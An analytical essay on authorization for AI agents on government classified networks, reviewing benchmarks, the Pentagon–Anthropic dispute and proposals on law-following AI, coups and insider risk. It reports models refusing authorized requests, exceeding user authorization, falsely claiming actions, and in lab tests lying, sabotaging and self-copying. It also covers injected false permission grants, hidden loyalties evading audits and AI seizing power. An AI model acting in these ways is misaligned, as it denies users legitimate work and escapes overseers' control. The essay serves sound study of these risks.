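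None of the four gave the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of what the sender was allowed to do. SecLawAI passed on a first name from the chat app Telegram, where users can change their names at any time. IronClaw kept a reliable identifier for other purposes but dropped it before the message reached the model.

OpenClaw's developers chose this design because they assume that each assistant has one trusted owner. That assumption is reasonable for a personal assistant but not for an office where people with different permissions share an agent. The four programs are weak evidence about military systems, because those systems may give their models more information.

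### Pairs of requests that differ in one fact

*SudoBench* is also a benchmark, a standard set of test cases. It has 135 pairs of scenarios set at an invented consulting firm with six staff and two clients. The two scenarios in a pair contain the same request but differ in one fact about authorization, so the agent should carry out the request in one and refuse it in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right.

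Under this scoring, a model cannot do well by treating every request the same way. A model that always obeys fails the unauthorized half of every pair, and a model that always refuses fails the authorized half, so both score zero. A model that acted on half of all requests at random would pass about a quarter of the pairs (0.5 × 0.5).

In 45 of the pairs, the fact that changes is who is asking. These are the confused-deputy pairs, and they are the closest to the position of a cleared insider, because the software has verified the user's identity in both halves. The firm's access rules let contractors open the files of their own client only. As an illustration, suppose that two contractors ask the agent to email them a list of contacts at Redwood, one of the clients:

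| | Authorized half | Unauthorized half |
|---|---|---|
| Person asking | Stein, who works on the Redwood account | Fehr, who works on the Meridian account |
| Identity verified | Yes | Yes |
| Request | Email me the Redwood contact list | The same words |
| Client files the person may open | Redwood | Meridian |
| Correct response | Send the list | Refuse |

To tell the halves apart, the agent has to compare the request with the permissions of the person asking.

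The other 90 pairs concern instructions inside a document. A user asks the agent to read a memo and complete any tasks in it, and the memo contains a request to forward a client's contact list. In half the pairs, the memo's author changes from a verified colleague to an outsider or an unverified sender. In the rest, the author is always a verified colleague, but the session's permissions change. These pairs test whether a model wrongly treats a colleague's request as permission.

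Siu and colleagues compared five conditions. In the first four, the model received no information about authorization, a label giving the verified or unverified source of each document, a list of the session's permissions, or both the label and the list. The fifth added a check outside the model to block every unauthorized action. The researchers did not run the fifth condition separately, but calculated its results from the fourth by counting every unauthorized request as correctly stopped.

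| Condition | Authorized requests completed | Unauthorized requests not carried out | Both halves correct, all pairs | Both halves correct, confused-deputy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization information | 61.0% | 40.1% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Source labels | 63.2% | 54.4% | 20.1% | 6.0% |
| Permission list | 61.0% | 83.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Both | 62.9% | 85.6% | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Both, with an outside check | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% | 68.9% |

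The 5.8 percent in the top row reflects chance. Without authorization information, the model gets the same input for both halves of a pair, so it can pass only if it happens to answer that input differently each time. A more capable model would therefore do no better in this condition. If passes are due to chance, models should get both halves backward about as often as they get both right, and they got both backward in 4.7 percent of pairs.

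### When a verified user asks for too much

Models carried out the unauthorized request in about 68 percent of the confused-deputy pairs when they had no authorization information, and in 18 percent when they had both the permission list and source labels. Almost all of the drop came from the permission list. Source labels hardly helped because these pairs depend on what the user may do, not on who wrote a document.

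The averages cover ten models, tested in April and May 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen 3.6 Plus, MiMo v2.5 Pro and GLM 5.1. Their behavior varied widely. Even with full information, Grok 4.20 refused only 32 percent of unauthorized requests across all pairs, and it accounted for nearly half of all unauthorized actions. The other nine refused about 92 percent on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, with 64.4 percent of pairs correct.

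Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these rankings are out of date and the error rates may be too. The benefit of giving a model the permission list is likely to last longer, since nine of the ten models improved significantly on the confused-deputy pairs when they had it.

A model sometimes claimed to have sent a message without sending it, and the scoring counted this as a correct refusal if the request was unauthorized. But when Siu and colleagues excluded refusals that didn't cite the user's authorization, the confused-deputy score with full information fell only from 51.8 to 50.7 percent. The scoring was also lenient because it checked whether the model had used the right tool but not whether it had picked the right file.

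The researchers repeated the test in an invented hospital, where the score on confused-deputy pairs was 39.3 percent with the permission list. That figure is a rough estimate because there were only 15 such pairs. The models did especially poorly on differences in seniority, such as when a junior doctor asked for a senior doctor's power to change records.

### Refusing people who have permission

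Better information made models much less likely to carry out unauthorized requests but barely changed how they handled authorized ones. Even with both the source labels and the permission list, they failed 37 percent of authorized requests. GPT-5.4 refused nearly every unauthorized request but completed only a third of the authorized ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, because full information raised the share of authorized requests it completed from 32 to 60 percent.

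Siu and colleagues had another model classify 500 of these failures:

| Reason for failing an authorized request | Share |
|---|---|
| The model objected that the material was sensitive | 22% |
| The model said that permission was missing when it was not | 12% |
| Another reason, such as confusion about the task | 33% |
| Unclear | 33% |

The "unclear" share is large partly because the classifier received only the first 200 to 250 characters of each response. Some runs also failed because the software stopped each run after five turns and could not supply every file that a model tried to read. Leaving out the runs that hit the five-turn limit raises the completion rate with full information from 62.9 to 66.7 percent. The 37 percent of runs not completed is therefore an upper limit on how often models deliberately refused.

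Models' refusals apparently depended on the kind of file as well as on the user's permissions. In confused-deputy pairs about personnel or finance files, models with full information carried out neither request about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent in pairs about another client's files or sending data outside the firm.

That habit would be a serious problem on JWICS, where almost everything is sensitive. An analyst whose assistant refused a third of authorized requests would soon stop using it or ask for one that refused less, as the Pentagon did in its draft contract with OpenAI. But training a model to refuse less could make it behave like Grok 4.20, which completed 79 percent of authorized requests and most of the unauthorized ones. Such a model would be acceptable only if something else blocked unauthorized requests.

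### Whether the model or the software should check

Siu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding software should enforce permissions. For a confused-deputy request the argument is very strong. The software can look up Fehr's name in the access list and block the email, whatever the model decides. A lookup gives the same answer every time, while a model that is right 92 percent of the time gives a persistent user more chances. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

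1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

Repeated attempts are not fully independent. When the researchers ran each model five times on a small set of pairs, the result was the same every time for 80 percent of the pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93 percent with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Repeating a request word for word would therefore help an insider less than the formula suggests, but a determined insider would try different wording.

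False text in a document can also mislead a model about permissions, although it cannot change a separate access list. Siu and colleagues added two kinds of false statement to documents, one of which said that the session's permissions now included the necessary access. The models acted on the false statements in 25 of 300 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants of permission. Six models never acted on either kind, but 15 attempts of each kind are too few to show that they are safe. A model that accepted one kind 18 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of rejecting all 15 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

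Many developers do not add such a check. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that common agent frameworks, by default, treat giving an agent a tool as authorizing what it does with that tool. Letting an agent send email, for instance, does not settle whether it may send a particular file to a particular person.

A study of database queries gives further evidence for separating the two jobs. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) added access rules to 233 databases from two public collections, Spider and BIRD. Each database had four roles. One could read everything, another only some tables, a third only some columns of each table, and the last very little. An ordinary program worked out whether each role's permissions covered the data needed to answer each question, which produced about 55,000 cases with known answers.

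They then compared two designs. In the one-step design, a model read the question and the rules and either wrote a database query or refused. In the two-step design, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules. The table shows the share of forbidden questions each design refused on Spider, and the share of its refusals that were correct, when the instructions contained no worked examples.

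| Model | Forbidden questions refused: one step → two steps | Refusals that were correct: one step → two steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% → 86% | 91% → 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 92% → 87% | 76% → 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% → 88% | 94% → 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% → 84% | 64% → 91% |

A separate check gave every model a better balance between the two measures, including on BIRD. When the instructions included examples, the check still helped three of the models but made GPT-4o-mini worse. All four are small, old models that current ones have far surpassed, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an agency would see today. Klisura and colleagues also found that longer and more complicated rules made every design less reliable. This matters for intelligence networks, where a user's permissions may combine a clearance level, several compartments and individual restrictions.

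The checker in the two-step design was still a language model, and it missed between 12 and 16 percent of the forbidden questions on Spider. Once a query has been written, ordinary software can check the tables and columns it names against the user's permissions, as databases routinely do. Klisura and colleagues object that leaving everything to the database is also risky, because a model can reveal how restricted tables are organized even if the database never returns their contents. The remedy is to check permissions earlier and withhold that information from the model too, rather than trust the model's judgment.

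An outside check can block a tool call but cannot make a model carry out a proper request, which is why the best possible score in *SudoBench* was only 63 percent. It also works less well for instructions hidden in documents. Whether the agent may forward a contact list can depend on whether the user or an outsider's memo prompted it, and an access list does not record that. The software would have to trace which text led to each action. Some experimental systems, such as CaMeL, approach this, but the programs that Siu and colleagues examined do not attempt it.

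### What to pass on to a colleague

A permission check also works poorly when a user may read everything involved but should not share all of it. Someone writing to a supplier might properly open a file that contains both the delivery schedule and the highest price the company would pay. The agent has to send the schedule and leave out the price. The participant-aware rule that Bhatt and colleagues proposed would withhold the whole file if the supplier could not open it, which could keep the supplier from getting the schedule.

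*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment in 125 simulated workplace tasks. An agent searched a user's emails, chats and meeting notes and then wrote to a manager, subordinate, colleague or outsider. A task normally involved four pieces of information the recipient needed and four the recipient should not receive. The design follows contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the right to pass on information depends on the recipient and the setting.

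The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, Grok-3, Kimi-K2, Qwen-2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all nine. The share of tasks in which an agent disclosed at least one sensitive item ranged from 15.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 percent for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1's low rate is less impressive because it passed on only 53 percent of the information that recipients needed. GPT-5 passed on 93 percent and disclosed something sensitive in 27.8 percent of tasks.

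An ordinary request to be thorough made GPT-5 disclose more sensitive information, and pointing it to particular sources nearly doubled the share of tasks with a disclosure. Telling it to withhold sensitive information reduced that share from 27.8 to 21.3 percent, but GPT-5 also left out more of what the recipient needed. Agents were generally more careful with outsiders than with people in the same company. If this carried over to a government network, agents would be least careful with other cleared employees.

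These rates are less certain than the ones in *SudoBench* because a language model judged whether each item had been disclosed, and it agreed with human judges 83 to 91 percent of the time. A single false report of disclosure fails a whole task. If the judge made that mistake on 3 percent of items, it would wrongly fail about 11 percent of four-item tasks in which the agent had disclosed nothing (1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.11). Singapore's AI safety institute also warns that automated and human judgments can differ in such tests, and that agents can expose sensitive data in routine use, without an attacker, when they misjudge the data or the audience (Singapore AISI, 2026).

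*CI-Work* comes closer to testing need-to-know than the other tests, because the agent has to judge what a particular person should receive for a particular task, as a custodian does when deciding whether to hand over a paper file. But the test assumes that the user giving the instructions is honest.

Agents also exceed limits that users set for them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs with four models. The rate was 14.0 percent when the agent consulted the user before finishing the task and 21.6 percent when it did not. The researchers did not randomly assign which agents consulted the user, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks. Asking the user is a sensible way to prevent mistakes such as deleting the wrong files, but it does not protect against a user who wants the agent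 to do something improper, because that user will approve the request.

### Permitted requests with no proper purpose

*SudoBench* and the database tests measure whether an agent checks that a user has permission for a request, but not whether it checks that the request has a proper purpose. An agent with a perfect score, or an assistant that followed Bhatt and colleagues' rule, would have helped Manning and Teixeira, because their accounts had access to the files they wanted.

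The confused-deputy test fits one part of Snowden's case much better. An agent that enforced the NSA's refusal would have turned him down while he used his own account, but not once he borrowed a colleague's certificate. *SudoBench* does not test for borrowed credentials because it assumes the software has identified the user correctly.

Researchers could use the paired design to vary the purpose of a request. A technician with access to a report on Ukraine would ask for it in one half because an analyst could not get it to load, and in the other out of curiosity. If the technician typed the same request both times, the two halves would look identical to the model, as they did in *SudoBench* when it had no authorization information. The model could then pass only by chance, however capable it was. Asking for a reason would have the same weakness as the FBI's written reasons, since a dishonest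 technician could type that the report would not load.

The model would need information from another source, such as a record that the analyst had reported a fault. A history of the technician's requests might also help, since repeated questions about the war are more suspicious than a single one. *SudoBench* starts each scenario with an empty history and stops it after five turns, so it cannot measure whether a model would notice a pattern built up over dozens of requests.

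## Proposals for how government AI should treat a cleared requester

An AI agent can learn from an access list which files a technician may open, but not whether the technician has a good reason to open them. Pentagon officials, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether the AI should consider the reason.

### The "all lawful purposes" position

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. His memo (Department of War, 2026, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) also directed them to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic refused such a term, which led to its break with the Pentagon.

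In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon refused to let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use. On this view, Congress, the president and the courts decide what the military may do, and a private company should not add its own conditions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company's two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, did not affect operational decisions. Breaking Defense reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the department had "no interest" in either use, but the department still objected to the limits.

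Officials also doubted they could rely on the software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He noted that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael feared the company might disable the software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

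On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the statute covers anyone who could manipulate a product to deny its function, and Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at subversive and deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

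This dispute concerns what a company may forbid the department to do, so it does not settle what an assistant should do when one employee asks for a file. The department could insist on "any lawful use" in its contracts and still set up its assistants to question a technician who asks about a foreign war. Michael told DefenseScoop that the department needed guardrails, as long as companies tuned them for military work.

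A purpose check approved by an agency would also be consistent with President Trump's instructions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI that officials can monitor and correct, and bars companies from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. It defines the chain of command as the people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective".

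Hegseth's memo nonetheless favors access. It authorizes the Pentagon's AI office to direct the release of any department data to "cleared users with valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines, but does not explain how to establish that a purpose is valid. An office that denies the AI office's request for data must justify the denial within seven days. The 1995 order on access, by contrast, required the holder of a secret to confirm the recipient's need before sharing it. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

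Relying on lawfulness is weak mainly because a request often looks lawful at the time. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Van Buren* that opening a permitted file for a bad reason can break workplace rules without being a federal computer crime. If "lawful" includes need-to-know, the assistant has to learn a request's purpose to recognize that it is unlawful, but if need-to-know is left out, the assistant would have helped Teixeira, who had a clearance but no need to know.

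A defender of the position can answer that agencies should limit what each account can open instead of relying on software to infer motives. This answer is good in the case of Teixeira, whose job as a technician never required him to open intelligence reports, but weaker for Manning, whose work as an analyst required broad access.

### OpenAI's contract and the company's own safeguards

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording but kept some checks. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The company keeps control of its safety software, including classifiers (programs that label requests or answers by type), and has cleared engineers and safety researchers involved in the work. According to Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI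 strikes defense deal*, OpenAI had earlier accepted "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil because its models already contained so many safeguards.

Some of the contract's limits depend on purpose. It refers to directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose" for handling private information. In March 2026 the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. An employee who asks for everything known about a named man in Ohio may be following up a call from a foreign spy, or checking on a former partner's new boyfriend. A classifier that receives only the typed request cannot distinguish these purposes.

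OpenAI designed its safeguards mainly against large-scale abuses by the department, such as mass surveillance. A leaker who asked for summaries of five reports would not trigger any of these safeguards. Involving company staff lets people outside the department see how it uses the system, but each of them becomes another cleared insider.

### Asking about purpose and scale

Developers already ask their models to consider why a person wants something. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for model behavior, lets a model refuse a normally acceptable request if the user reveals an intention to cause harm. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response to the whole group. The model should help with a harmless subject even if some of those people have bad motives, but refuse to help with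 a very dangerous one even if only a tiny fraction do.

That method suits a public chatbot, which knows little about its users. A government assistant could also check the agency's records, and it could choose a milder response than refusal. The table shows how such an assistant might respond to requests like those in the earlier cases. The responses are illustrations, not any agency's policy. In every row, the user's account has permission to open the files.

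| Request | What the agency's records show | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst asks for a report on the region she covers | The report matches her assignment | Answer |
| A technician asks for an estimate of Ukrainian losses | No repair request mentions the report | Ask for a reason and check it against the repair records |
| An analyst asks to export a quarter of a million cables | His assignment covers one country | Wait for a second person to approve |
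| An administrator searches the drives of people who are deciding whether to hire him | He has a personal interest and no repair request | Block the search and alert the security office |

Software could apply some of these rules without a language model. A limit on exports needs only a counter, and conflicts of interest could be checked against a list. A model is more useful for comparing a request with a loosely worded assignment, or for detecting that thirty small questions together reveal a secret plan. But the requester can mislead a model, so an agency would be unwise to let it lift a fixed limit on its own.

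Agencies would have to reserve the stronger responses for rare requests. Suppose that 100,000 people, about the number who use Maven, each make 20 requests a day, and the assistant holds one request in a thousand for a second person who takes five minutes to decide:

100,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2,000 held requests

2,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour days

Holding one request in a hundred for review would take about 208 reviewers. They would need to understand the work, and reviewers who approve nearly everything soon stop reading carefully.

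### Wrongful refusals, surveillance and withheld information

Current models often refuse people who have permission, and a purpose check would give them another reason to do so. An analyst tracking an attack in progress may have no time to justify a search. Agencies could let the assistant ask about the purpose of a request but not refuse it. In an emergency, the assistant could release the material at once and send the request to a reviewer afterward, much as the FBI's rules drop advance approval when a search could help prevent a death. This would delay honest users less, but a dishonest user could claim an emergency and get the material before anyone checked.

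Purpose checks would also create a detailed record of what employees are thinking about. An analyst who suspects that a program is illegal may need to read beyond her assignment before she can make a proper complaint to an inspector general. If the assistant asks why she wants the files, an honest answer could reach the managers she means to report. The agency could send such answers to the inspector general's office and forbid supervisors to read them, but she would still have some reason to distrust that arrangement, given the dispute over whether Snowden would have had protection from reprisals.

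The objection with the most historical support is that purpose checks would bring back the withholding of information that the 9/11 Commission criticized. An analyst with an unexpected idea often cannot explain in advance why an unfamiliar report matters.

An assistant could reduce this problem by telling the analyst that another office holds a relevant report, describing its subject in general terms and forwarding a request to that office, without disclosing the report itself. The analyst would then know what to ask for, which an analyst in 2001 often did not. This would not work where the existence of a report is secret, and the other office might still refuse or take a week to reply. For most material on SIPRNet, it would make more sense to allow people to read freely and question only unusual volume, copying or repeated interest outside a person's job.

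### AI that refuses to break the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars propose a narrower duty for AI. They argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the person in charge tells them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", loyal agents that would break the law for their users. The law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and the scholars think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is especially strong in government.

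This proposal works best against improper orders from senior officials. If an official told an agent to search surveillance data for a political rival, the agent could refuse regardless of the official's rank. The proposal helps less with a quiet leaker, because the agent may see no sign that anything illegal will follow. To catch an employee who hides a bad motive, an agent would also need purpose checks.

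Deciding what the law requires is a harder problem. A secret court approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records for years before an appeals court held that it had violated the statute. An agent that deferred to the secret court would have carried out the program. An agent that refused because of its own reading of the statute would have overruled judges, and a different model might have reached the opposite conclusion. Limiting refusals to clear violations is the most practical answer, but it would not stop an agent from carrying out disputed programs like that one.

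Officials could also change the rules. OpenAI's contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stood when it was signed, so that later changes would not loosen the limits on its system. This protects against a sudden change in policy, but it would also preserve old rules that Congress had good reason to replace. The White House memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, but it does not require an AI system to refuse an unlawful order. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, called the memorandum's treatment of legal limits "lip service".

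### Human refusal as a check on power

A government that wants to do something illegal usually needs many people's help. Soldiers, analysts and technicians can refuse, delay, complain to an inspector general or tell the public. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI able to do these people's jobs could make their cooperation unnecessary. A head of government or a military commander could use systems that obey one person in place of staff who might object.

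They also warn that someone could secretly train a system to serve a particular person while it appeared to serve everyone, or that a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself. Their remedies include rules that stop AI from assisting a coup, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several groups. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests a related limit inside AI companies, where access to the most advanced systems would depend on need and possibly on a security clearance.

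A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that an illegal operation needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

If obedient AI agents take over all but three of the jobs, the chance falls to:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

The first figure is too high because real people influence one another and leaders choose staff they expect to obey. But giving 47 AI agents a 5 percent chance each of refusing would not restore the old protection, because copies of one model tend to respond to the same request in the same way and would probably all obey or all refuse. Depending on how well it is trained, a model could therefore be a stronger check than people are or no check at all.

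Skeptics can point out that people are an unreliable check. Many NSA employees worked on the phone records program, and no public record shows any of them stopping it. A person who decides alone that an order is wrong may be mistaken, and may release far more than the public needed to know. As the argument over Snowden showed, the freedom to expose wrongdoing is hard to separate from the freedom to leak. Still, an agency can punish a leaker afterward, while a seizure of power may be impossible to undo, so I doubt the failures of human staff justify removing them from decisions about surveillance or force.

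Building refusal into AI also gives power to whoever trains it. A company could write rules that block lawful operations it dislikes, which is what the Pentagon accused Anthropic of doing. Publishing the rules and buying models from several companies would reduce this power. The White House memorandum already calls for multiple vendors, though to keep AI available rather than to preserve dissent.

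In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter raised a different danger, that AI systems with goals of their own could take power for themselves after helping a person stage a coup. That person would have had to trust the AI with the means of taking power, and few people would be left to control it. Even if the systems had handed power to the person who gave the orders, the coup's success would not necessarily show that AI reliably obeys people.

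The check can also weaken without a coup or an illegal order. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that flexible policies on AI use wear away human judgment in ways that are hard to notice and harder to reverse. An officer who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day remains formally responsible for each but has little chance to object to any.

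### Treating the AI as an insider

An AI agent with access to secret files also resembles a cleared insider. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that the usual official definition of an insider threat requires authorized access and actions that harm national security, whether or not the insider intends harm. An agent can meet both conditions. It might leak a secret by mistake or pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. But most insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so agencies may not apply them to AI.

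In laboratory tests, models have lied to their overseers, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that these artificial tests do not prove that models will behave the same way in an agency. Pentagon officials also worry about deliberate tampering. Michael said that a rogue developer could "poison the model" (Fortune, 2026). At the appeals court hearing in the Anthropic case, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

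Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models under realistic conditions, monitor them continuously, and limit what a model could do if it evaded both the tests and the monitoring. Agencies would also define which behavior disqualifies a model from access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares these measures with personnel security, which means vetting and supervising trusted staff. Paul Martin formerly ran security for the UK Parliament, and Sarah Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. The table draws on both papers and adds further limits of the comparison.

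| Measure for people | Closest measure for AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Tests before deployment and records of how developers trained the model | A model has no debts, relatives or work history to check |
| Continuous vetting | New tests after every update | One update can change thousands of copies at once |
| Monitoring on the network | Logging the agent's actions and blocking dangerous ones | An agent can act faster than a person can review |
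| Least privilege | Access limited to the current task | One agent may serve many users with different needs |
| Threat of dismissal or prison | Withdrawal of the model's access | A model has no career or freedom to lose |

AI's advantage is that testers can put a model through thousands of staged temptations in a few days, which nobody can do with a human applicant. They would often have to hurry, because Hegseth's memo calls for the Pentagon to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release. Tests can also miss what matters most. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside testers rarely detected a hidden loyalty in small models, even when they knew whom it served.

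Martin and Mercer warn that AI could accumulate access as employees do when they change jobs and keep their old permissions. An agent might also persuade a manager that it cannot finish a task without more access. Limiting access to one task at a time would help with both problems. It would also reduce the damage from an honest mistake, a hidden loyalty or an attacker's instructions, even if no one knew which was the cause.

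Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. An agent usually acts because somebody asked it to. If a secret leaks through an agent, the model may have misbehaved, or it may have done what a dishonest analyst asked. The file server's log could look the same in both cases, so investigators would need a record that links each action to the request behind it. Vetting the model also reveals nothing about its user, and even a trustworthy agent could help a cleared requester who had lied about the purpose.

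The proposals conflict most directly over what an agent should do when it discovers wrongdoing. People worried about coups see an AI that exposes an illegal order as replacing a lost human safeguard, but to an insider-threat office, sending classified evidence to a journalist is a leak. Pistillo and colleagues list this kind of whistleblowing among the risks. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's *Model Spec* both discourage models from reporting people to outsiders on their own initiative. An agent can refuse an order without disclosing anything, so agencies could allow refusal and send any report to an inspector general with the right clearance. That would preserve part of the human check, but it would depend on the inspector general being independent of whoever gave the order.
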